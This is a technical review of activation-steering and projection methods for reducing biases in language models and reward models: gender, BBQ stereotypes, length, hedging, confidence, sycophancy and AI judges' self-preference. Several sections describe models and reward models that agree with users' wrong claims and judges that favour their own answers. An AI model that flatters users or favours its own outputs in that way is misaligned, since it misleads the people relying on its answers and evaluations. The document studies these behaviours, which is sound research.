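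Results from *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) suggest that removing gender bias can severely reduce a model's ability to recognise gender. The researchers asked eight language models which gender a sentence indicated, and measured bias as the gap between the probabilities of a female and a male answer. They replaced words that state a gender with neutral ones in half of the dataset and left the other half unchanged. Projecting out a gender direction at a single layer reduced the typical gap from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.50 to 0.07 in Ministral-8B. In other models, gaps of up to 0.37 remained.

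They count this as a reduction in bias, but the gap should be large when a sentence states that someone is a woman. A gap near zero across the whole test set implies that Mistral-Nemo could no longer report a gender even when the sentence gave it. The measure counts correct recognition as bias, a mistake that Shan and Mueller avoid by using a separate name task.

### Steering between biased and unbiased answers

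Another option is a steering vector estimated from pairs of contrasting examples. What it encodes depends on how the examples in each pair differ. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) and *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) contrast two answers to the same question. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two paragraphs. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) contrasts two versions of a person's record.

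| Method | The examples in a pair differ in | The vector may encode |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ steering | The letter of the chosen answer | A stereotype, or a habit of answering "unknown" |
| FairSteer | "Not enough information" or the stereotyped answer | Mainly a habit of answering "unknown" |
| BiasGym | A stereotyped or an unbiased paragraph | A stereotype, or a negative tone |
| Counterfactual steering | Race, sometimes with related facts | The group |

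BBQ is a set of about 58,000 multiple-choice questions about social bias. One question describes a meeting between a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old and asks who forgot about it. The options are the two people and some version of "unknown". In half of the questions, including this one, the text doesn't give the answer, so "unknown" is correct. In the other half it does, and the answer may fit the stereotype or contradict it. A model that always answered "unknown" would score 50%.

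Siddique and colleagues computed a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias, such as age or religion, and added it to one layer of Mistral 7B. Each vector was the first principal component of the differences between 300 pairs. As they increased the vector's strength, accuracy on the BBQ questions set aside for tuning rose by up to 13.6 points, while accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.8 points. Beyond the strength that gave this gain, accuracy on BBQ fell too. On the test questions, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 67.3% for age and from 51.2% to 58.0% for religion.

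These scores are above 50%, so the steered model can't have answered "unknown" every time. It may still have done so too often. The paper reports a single accuracy for ambiguous and unambiguous questions together, so a model scoring 67.3% could have got every ambiguous question right and only about 35% of the unambiguous ones.

FairSteer's pairs make a habit of answering "unknown" more likely, because they all come from ambiguous questions and the unbiased example always gives that answer. Li and colleagues averaged the activation differences over 110 pairs and added the resulting vector only when a classifier labelled the activation as biased. Without the classifier, the vector lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ from 71.0% to 62.2%, and Mistral-7B's from 62.2% to 59.8%. It raised the accuracy of two Llama-2 models that started below 50%. A tendency to answer "unknown" would produce this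 pattern, because it would move every model's score towards 50%.

Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose to 90.2% with the classifier. This overstates how well the method would work on new questions, because Li and colleagues trained the classifier on most of the BBQ questions they used to evaluate the method. They also trained it to treat all MMLU answers as unbiased. The full method lowered the MMLU score by no more than 0.4 points, but that mainly shows that the classifier rarely switched the steering on there.

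### A lower bias score without less bias

BBQ's own bias score can hide the same problem. For ambiguous questions, it is

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1).

Suppose a model names a person in 60 of 100 ambiguous questions and picks the stereotyped person in 45 of those. The second factor is 2 × 45/60 − 1 = 0.5, and accuracy is 40%, so the score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. After steering, the model names a person in only 20 questions and picks the stereotyped person in 15. The second factor is still 0.5, but the score falls by two thirds, to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, even though the model still picks the stereotyped person 75% of the time when it names someone.

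In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), steering with a vector from contrast pairs lowered the bias score in all 11 categories of BBQ, but it lowered the preference for stereotyped answers in only eight. It also changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 20.8% of 1,500 unambiguous questions, even though the text contained the answer. Building the vector from the gradients of the answer options' scores instead reduced the distortion. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found a similar problem with prompting. Prompts telling a model to avoid bias improved its accuracy on ambiguous questions but sharply lowered it on unambiguous ones.

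The habit could also explain why the vectors transfer so well between groups. Li and colleagues computed one vector for each category of BBQ, and every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.90. They conclude that the model encodes fairness in a similar way for all groups. But every vector contrasts "unknown" with a named person, so the vectors would be similar even if the model encoded each stereotype differently. Vectors can agree because of something all the prompts share, as in Braun and colleagues' experiments with instructions. The bias classifiers, by contrast, transferred poorly. Each was more than 90% accurate on its own category but typically less than 80% accurate on others.

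FairSteer's transfer to other question formats also fits this explanation. On UNQOVER, a set of questions that lack the information needed to answer them, FairSteer raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 20.8% to 58.0%. CrowS-Pairs, which has no "unknown" option, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, with 50% as the ideal. Llama-3-8B's score fell only from 67.8% to 66.8%, and no other model improved by more than 1.5 points.

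Siddique and colleagues' vectors did somewhat better on StereoSet, which also compares stereotyped sentences with alternatives. On a scale where 100 is ideal, the score rose from 58.2 to 62.5 for gender and from 65.9 to 68.9 for race, but fell from 87.6 to 83.5 for religion. These vectors may therefore contain some information about stereotypes. There is similar evidence for FairSteer in free text. When GPT-4 rated out of 100 how stereotyped the models' writing was, Vicuna-13B's score fell from 20.3 to 14.2, although Llama-3-8B's hardly changed.

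### Contrasting stereotyped text

BiasGym estimates its vector without using multiple-choice answers. To make a stereotype easier to find, Islam and colleagues first added one new token to the model's vocabulary. They trained only this token's vectors, using 500 paragraphs describing people from an invented country as, for example, always late. The model then produced strongly stereotyped text when a prompt contained the token.

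They used the token in two ways. The first was steering, where they paired each stereotyped paragraph with an unbiased one and added the average difference between their activations as a vector. Paragraphs differ in much more than a stereotype, so this vector may also make the text more positive or more bland. The second was to find attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) that favoured the stereotyped answer when the question contained the token, and switch those heads off.

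A judge model rated the text the models then wrote about real countries from 0 (no stereotype) to 3 (a strong stereotype). The average for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 1.34 to 0.47 with steering and to 0.38 with the heads switched off. However, both versions also used a prompt designed to reduce stereotypes, which lowered the score to 0.62 on its own. A separate comparison without this prompt is more informative. Switching off 12 random heads in the original model lowered the score to 1.19, while switching off 12 heads that the researchers had found using only the token lowered it to 0.91. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was much smaller, with scores of 1.22 and 1.14 respectively.

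The two versions affected MMLU accuracy differently. Switching off 30 heads lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 61% to 56% but didn't change Mistral-7B's. The steering vector left accuracy unchanged to the nearest percentage point in all five models, but Islam and colleagues applied it at only one strength, so its effect on accuracy at higher strengths is unknown.

Both versions transferred to 66 stereotype sentences that were not used in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.03 with steering and to 0.15 with the heads switched off. The researchers' own version of FairSteer also reached 0.03, so the new token was not necessary for this result. They did not test whether the models could still answer factual questions about the countries, the ability most at risk if the edit removes recognition of the group along with the stereotype.

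### Changing the group in a person's record

Anderson and colleagues' method, from November 2026, contrasts groups instead of answers. They tested it on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, so the results are not direct evidence about language models. They used two datasets, one on urinary tract infections in young children and one on whether defendants reoffend.

For each person, the researchers created a second record with a different race. In one version only the race changed, while in the other a language model also changed any facts it classified as dependent on race. The researchers measured the effect of race as the average difference between the predicted probabilities for the two records. They computed the steering vector from the difference between the two records' activations at layer 10.

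The table shows the results at the main steering strength. In each cell, the first number is the change in the effect of race, and the second is the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Tested on infections | Tested on reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Infections, only race changed | −0.154; −5.5 | −0.089; −4.3 |
| Reoffending, only race changed | −0.125; −1.0 | +0.165; −2.5 |
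| Infections, related facts changed too | −0.021; 0 | −0.018; −2.0 |
| Reoffending, related facts changed too | −0.088; 0 | −0.046; −0.6 |

The effect of race fell in seven of the eight tests, including all four in which the vector came from the other dataset. In the eighth, it fell slightly as the strength increased to about half the main setting, then rose well above its original level. Of the accuracy losses of 2.5 points or less, only the 2.0-point loss was statistically significant. Changing related facts as well as race reduced the effect less, with little loss of accuracy. Anderson and colleagues suggest that changing race alone can create unrealistic records, and that the vector therefore partly encodes how unusual the records are.

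They take the transfer between datasets as a sign that the model represents race in the same way for both tasks. But switching off layer 10 had reduced the effect of race by only 1.6%, and adding the same vector to every record's activations doesn't change the difference between any two records at that layer. Adding a large vector may move all the predicted probabilities closer together, which would shrink the effect of race whatever the vector encoded. Steering with a random vector of the same length would test this, but the paper does not report that comparison.

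## Length, confidence, sycophancy and self-preference in models that judge answers

Developers also use models to judge other models' answers, and the attribute that biases a judge is often partly relevant to an answer's quality. For example, agreeing with a user is correct when the user is right.

A *reward model* gives each answer a number, its reward, which should be higher for better answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first is

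p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A reward model's last layer, or *reward head*, is usually linear. It computes the reward w·h + b from the activation h at the end of the answer. Developers use rewards to pick the best of several answers, or to train a chatbot, which learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. An *AI judge* is an ordinary language model that a developer prompts to compare answers.

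### Length, hedging and position

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in five reward models and tried to project them out. Three are Skywork models built on different language models, one is from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

For each bias, they took the difference between the mean activations for matched answers and projected it out of the last layer's activations, just before the reward head. For length, the two answers were a correct solution to a school maths problem (171 words on average) and a wordier rewrite of it (477 words). For hedging, they were "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". For position, the correct answer appeared at different places in a list of options.

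With a linear head, this makes the two versions' average rewards equal on the data used for fitting, so only the results on new answers and on general accuracy are informative.

The table shows how often each model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one, before and after the length edit.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
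| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa rewarded length and could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems, so after the edit it performed at chance. The newer models penalised long solutions, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias toward length. The edit removed most of that penalty in three of them, with almost no loss of performance on short solutions. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was not statistically significant.

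The result was clearest for hedging. Before the edit, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The edit also uncovered information about when the model was likely to be right. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version almost every time, whether it had ranked that question's answers correctly (99.7%) or not (98.6%). Afterwards, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 33.7% of the time when it had not.

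Position bias was harder to reduce. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. But for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, and for Skywork-Llama-8B it didn't fall at all.

The edits reduced general accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, the five-model average fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both after the length edit alone and after Fein and colleagues combined the edits for length, position, hedging and stated confidence (described below). The largest loss for a competent model was 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues tested statistically only whether accuracy fell by less than 5 points. That threshold is lenient, because about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

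An edit can remove much of the reward signal while barely changing how a model ranks answers. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the hedging edit shrank the average reward gap between better and worse answers on RewardBench2 from 20.2 to 5.2, but accuracy only fell from 89.4% to 89.3%. The direction estimated from hedges accounted for about three quarters of the gap, far more than hedging could plausibly explain. Other directions evidently still contained enough information to rank the answers. This hardly matters to a developer who picks the highest-scoring answer, but one who trains a chatbot on the rewards may have to rescale them.

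The length edit also helped when a reward model had to choose the best of 64 answers. On new maths problems, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. For open-ended prompts, the researchers estimated a new length direction from answers to similar prompts instead of reusing the one from maths.

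### The same edit can improve or ruin calibration

In another experiment, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer high confidence on questions where it ranks the right answer first, and low confidence on the rest. They measured the rank correlation between the preferred confidence level and whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. Then they removed a direction for each confidence level at several strengths. A strength of 1 is ordinary projection, and 0.5 removes half of each component.

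| Reward model | Unedited | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Ordinary projection more than doubled Skywork-Qwen-8B's calibration but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's by almost two thirds. Fein and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model mostly rewarded confident wording for its own sake, whereas the Llama model's preference for confidence already reflected the likelihood of being right. If so, the same method removed a bias from the Qwen model but task knowledge from the Llama model.

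A developer could not have predicted this from the prompts or the method, because both were identical. Half strength was safer and did not lower calibration in any model, but a developer needs questions with known answers to find the best strength for a particular model.

### Agreement with right and wrong users

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate. A model can learn it from the reward model used to train it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts that contained users' misconceptions. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the misconception received a higher average reward than answers that corrected it.

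Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy by adding a user's suggested answer to each question. To estimate the direction to remove, they used pairs in which the assistant gave either the suggested answer or a different one. The table averages their results over four sets of questions. In the first column, the user suggests a wrong answer to questions where the model ranks the answers correctly on its own. In the second, the user suggests the right answer to questions the model gets wrong on its own.

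| Reward model | Agreement with wrong users | Agreement with right users |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

The edit reduced agreement with users who were wrong in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and in all 17 it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On average, agreement fell by about 6 points when users were wrong and 24 points when they were right.

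This trade-off can arise even with a simple internal representation. Suppose the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that the first answer is better, and the model adds 2 to the reward of whichever answer the user suggests. On one question, the model's own scores favour the right answer by 1, but the user suggests the wrong one, so the bonus makes the model choose it. On another, the model's own scores favour the wrong answer by 1, but the user suggests the right one, so the bonus corrects the mistake. Removing the bonus would fix the first question but make the model wrong on the second. The model's own scores can't show that the second user should be trusted, because they favour the wrong answer on that question.

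Some bonus for the answer a user suggests is justified if users are right more often than chance. If they pick the right one of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, Bayes' rule gives a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A bonus of 2 would be correct if users were right 88% of the time, and full projection, which removes the bonus, would be correct if they were right half the time. On this account, the bias is the excess in the bonus, and shrinking the bonus would work better than deleting it. Fein and colleagues varied the strength of projection only for confidence, so their experiment doesn't show how well a weaker edit would handle sycophancy.

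### Are some biases more complex than others?

Fein and colleagues call length, uncertainty and position biases *low-complexity*, meaning that a linear edit can correct them. They call sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models *high-complexity*, and describe these biases as entangled with useful signals. Because the labels depend on whether a linear edit works, they can't explain why it works.

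They looked for independent evidence with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the activations, and then trains another. If a bias lies along one direction, the first classifier should do well and the second should do little better than chance. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five reward models.

| Contrast | First classifier | Second classifier |
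|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Uncertainty | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Position | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Model style | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |
| Sycophancy | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |

The results support the label for uncertainty and mostly for length, although Skywork-Qwen-0.6B kept a second length direction. They don't clearly separate style from position. For both biases, the first classifier was moderately to highly accurate, and removing one direction left little for a classifier to detect in most models.

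The case for calling style complex is weak in other ways too. Fein and colleagues measured the style bias by correlating rewards with how much more probability one language model assigns to an answer than other models do. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, though it reached 0.37 for one pairing of reward model and language model. They call the bias complex without reporting any attempt to project a style direction out of the rewards.

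The edit removed a direction between agreeing and disagreeing, but the classifiers in the sycophancy row had to separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. Their low accuracy suggests that the last layer represents the two kinds of agreement similarly, which helps to explain why the edit reduced both. But it doesn't show that agreement in general is hard to capture with one direction.

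The difference between the biases may have a simpler explanation in how the pairs were constructed. For length and hedging, both responses in a pair gave the same answer, so correctness was largely held fixed. Agreeing and disagreeing responses give different answers, at most one of which is right, so the resulting direction can contain information about correctness as well as agreement.

### A gentler edit to the reward head

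A method from September 2026 reports more success with sycophancy. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave the activations alone and edit only the weights w of a linear reward head:

w′ = w − λ [(w·C) / (C·C)] C,

where C is the covariance between the activations and an attribute such as length, confidence or sycophancy. With λ = 1, this is what projecting C out of the activations would do to the reward. The method therefore belongs to the same family as the edit that Fein and colleagues used, but it chooses C and λ differently.

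To measure the attributes, Liu and colleagues train a variant of a sparse autoencoder and assign one of its features to each attribute. They train each feature on examples that differ naturally in its attribute and on rewrites that deliberately change it. For each attribute, the method uses the λ that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount. On a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect rewards and applies the edits for the top few. This step doesn't require knowing which answers are better.

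Editing along C, one attribute at a time, raised accuracy on three benchmarks by an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Combining several edits increased the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Editing instead along the direction that the autoencoder itself associates with the attribute raised accuracy by no more than 0.6 points.

These benchmarks concentrate on cases where a superficial attribute favours the worse answer, so a judge can score higher on them simply by reversing its preference. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports a misleading gain of this kind from an older correction, which estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. On one reward model, the correction raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, but lowered it from 88.4%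 to 59.6% where the better answer had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The paper's own method, which sets the neurons that track style most closely to their median values, avoided this trade-off, but on the same reward model it changed both accuracies by less than a point. BiasReducer limits accuracy loss, which makes such a large trade-off less likely, though its main results cover only the hardest of this benchmark's three parts.

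For sycophancy, Liu and colleagues trained two small chatbots, one with rewards from a Mistral-7B reward model and one with rewards from an edited version of it. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the chatbots' answers.

| Chatbot | Before training | Original rewards | Edited rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B, quality out of 10 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
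| Llama-3.2-3B, quality out of 10 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

Both chatbots were less sycophantic after training, and their rated quality did not fall. However, sycophancy was rare before training, and the edit combined corrections for several attributes, so the improvement may not come from a sycophancy direction.

The two papers measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Fein and colleagues count agreement with right and wrong users separately, while the main BiasReducer results give only an overall sycophancy rating. An edit that made the reward model score all agreement lower, whether the user was right or wrong, would lower that rating. The limit on accuracy loss might not rule out such an edit, because ordinary preference data may contain few questions where a user corrects the model. BiasReducer may still have found a better compromise, since it can shrink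 the reward for agreement without removing it. Researchers could test this by giving the edited Mistral model the same questions with right and wrong suggestions.

### Do sincere and sycophantic agreement have separate directions?

If a model represented sycophantic agreement separately from sincere agreement, a more precise edit could avoid the trade-off. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that language models do represent the two separately. They used arithmetic and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew, and computed one difference of means for agreement with false claims and another for agreement with true ones.

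In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophancy and sincere agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions moved moderately closer again from layer 30. Steering also seemed to separate them. Adding the sycophancy direction changed the rate of agreement with false claims by 16.6 points on average over the layers, while no other behaviour changed by more than about 1 point on average. Subtracting the sincere-agreement direction mainly lowered agreement with true claims.

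A flaw in the steering test makes this less convincing. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so a single direction for general agreement could produce both results. Steering the model to agree with everything would raise agreement only with false claims, because agreement with true ones was already at its maximum. Steering it to disagree with everything would mostly lower agreement with true claims, because agreement with false ones was already near zero.

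Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the model on harder questions, where 49.8% of its answers agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with true claims. The sycophancy vector changed agreement with misinformation 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. This is weak evidence, because a general agreement vector that changed both rates in proportion to their starting values would have a ratio of 8. The sincere-agreement vector is more informative because it changed agreement with true claims 2.9 times as much as it changed anything else, even though that rate started far lower. A single agreement direction would not be expected to do this.

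The separation may also arise partly because the direction represents falsehood rather than sycophancy. The researchers recorded activations after the model had answered, and sycophantic agreement always ends in a statement the model knows is false. Editing the direction could still discourage agreement with claims the model knows are false, but it wouldn't help on questions where the model doesn't know the answer and has to decide whether to trust the user. In Fein and colleagues' measurements, agreement with users who were right came entirely from such questions.

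The choice of layer may also matter. The two directions were furthest apart in the middle of the network, whereas the reward-model edits were made at the very end. Editing a middle layer of a reward model might therefore work better, but neither group tried it.

Even agreement with false claims may involve more than one mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a few early attention heads carry a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biases the answer. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the original answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found that steering works better in a subset of attention heads than in other parts of the model, and that these heads attend to the user's disagreement.

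### Sycophancy and willingness to learn from the prompt

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) offers more direct evidence of entanglement. It argues that a sycophantic model gives too much weight to what the user says, through the same process that lets it learn from any source in its prompt.

One study added claims to multiple-choice questions and varied who made them. Four frontier models followed wrong claims from experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than wrong claims from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. This is hard to explain if the model agrees mainly to please the user. But an unsupported claim from the user had more influence than the same claim from a neutral third party, so part of the effect is specific to users.

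Models that resisted users' suggestions also resisted those from more credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct. Steering vectors and prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates, even though the prompts mentioned only users. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open models.

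To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues found the 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to sycophantic answers, while protecting those that mattered for ordinary questions. They set these weights to zero, and did the same in Qwen2.5-7B. The models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and did about as well as before on general tasks. They could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. But they accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, even though the researchers had not used examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

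The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the weights were the same as before. Repeating the sycophancy selection on fresh examples reproduced 70–85% of its weights, so a third is a substantial but far from complete overlap. The weights that did not overlap might allow a more selective edit, which Shapira and colleagues leave as an open goal.

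These experiments changed weights in models that answer questions, so they don't directly explain why the projection failed in reward models. They do show that quite different methods have the same side effect, and that ordinary capability benchmarks can miss it.

### Steering a judge away from its own answers

AI judges seem to have a related problem called *self-preference*, a tendency to favour their own answers. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by steering. The judge compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. Three other models voted on which summary was better, and their majority served as the correct label. This divided the judge's votes into three groups:

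- unjustified self-votes, where it chose its own summary and the other models preferred GPT-3.5's
- justified self-votes, where everyone preferred its own summary
- justified votes for GPT-3.5's summary.

An ideal edit would reverse only the first group. The researchers computed one kind of vector as the difference between the mean activations for unbiased and biased votes. They trained a second kind by gradient descent to make the judge choose the other summary. They estimated each kind both with prompts that told the judge which summary was its own and with prompts that did not.

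| Vector | Unjustified self-votes reversed | Justified self-votes reversed | Votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Difference of means, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Trained, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Trained, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

Barzdukas and colleagues infer from the damage to justified votes that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear representation. For the difference-of-means vectors, a single direction that means "choose the other model's summary" explains the pattern better. With such a direction, the judge would reverse its self-votes whether or not they are justified and mostly keep its votes for GPT-3.5, which is roughly what the table shows.

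This reading is plausible because the researchers built the vectors by comparing biased votes, which were all for the judge's own summary, with unbiased votes, which included some for the other summary. The difference therefore partly reflects which summary the judge chose. Comparing unjustified with justified self-votes would be better, because the judge makes the same choice in both. This is the same remedy as estimating a gender direction among applicants with equal experience.

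The simple reading doesn't explain the trained vectors. With authors shown, the trained vector reversed most of the correct votes of both kinds and few of the biased ones, which looks more like general disruption. The experiment also can't distinguish "choose the other summary" from "choose the one that reads like GPT-3.5", because GPT-3.5 wrote all the alternatives. Testing pairs of summaries by two other models would help, because a vector that acts only on self-preference should not change those votes.

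In the same table, a prompt warning the judge about self-preference is listed as reversing none of the unjustified self-votes but all of the justified ones. This would make more sense if, at least in that row, the last two columns showed votes preserved instead of reversed. The text describes them as reversals throughout, but the odd row makes the exact pattern less certain.

The labels are a more serious problem. When the researchers checked the votes by hand, people agreed with the three-model majority in 90.5% of cases where the judge had voted for GPT-3.5 and 84.7% of justified self-votes, but in only 43.8% of supposedly unjustified self-votes. Because there were only two summaries to choose from, people sided with the judge on more than half of the supposedly unjustified votes. Reversing 97% of these votes would therefore have lowered the judge's agreement with people, from about 56%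 to 44% if the reversals were unrelated to people's preferences.

### Is it self-preference at all?

Even when the labels are right, a judge may vote for its own bad answer because the comparison is hard. A model that got a maths problem wrong may also fail to recognise the right solution, no matter who wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the steering experiment, controls for this. It replaces the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model and measures how often the judge votes for that one. If the judge votes for its own inferior answers more often than this, only the difference counts as self-preference.

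Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote probability of 39.1% on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. This was 6.8 points higher than the control, its average for other models' inferior answers, so most of the apparent self-preference was ordinary bad judging. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

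Some models still showed self-preference after this control. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19.3, and Gemma-2-9B had an excess self-preference of 22.9 points on AlpacaEval. The control is imperfect, because two answers that both lose to a third can still differ in quality. But the result was similar when Roytburg and colleagues required the other model to have given the same wrong answer, or to be about as capable overall.

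For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge in the steering experiment, the excess was at most 9.1 points on any of seven datasets and below zero on two. Roytburg and colleagues did not test Llama on the news summaries used for steering, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no excess on those. A vector estimated from Llama's unjustified self-votes may therefore mostly reflect mistakes that Llama would also have made about summaries it did not write. The vector's failure to preserve good votes is weak evidence about how Llama represents self-preference, because the examples may have contained little of it.
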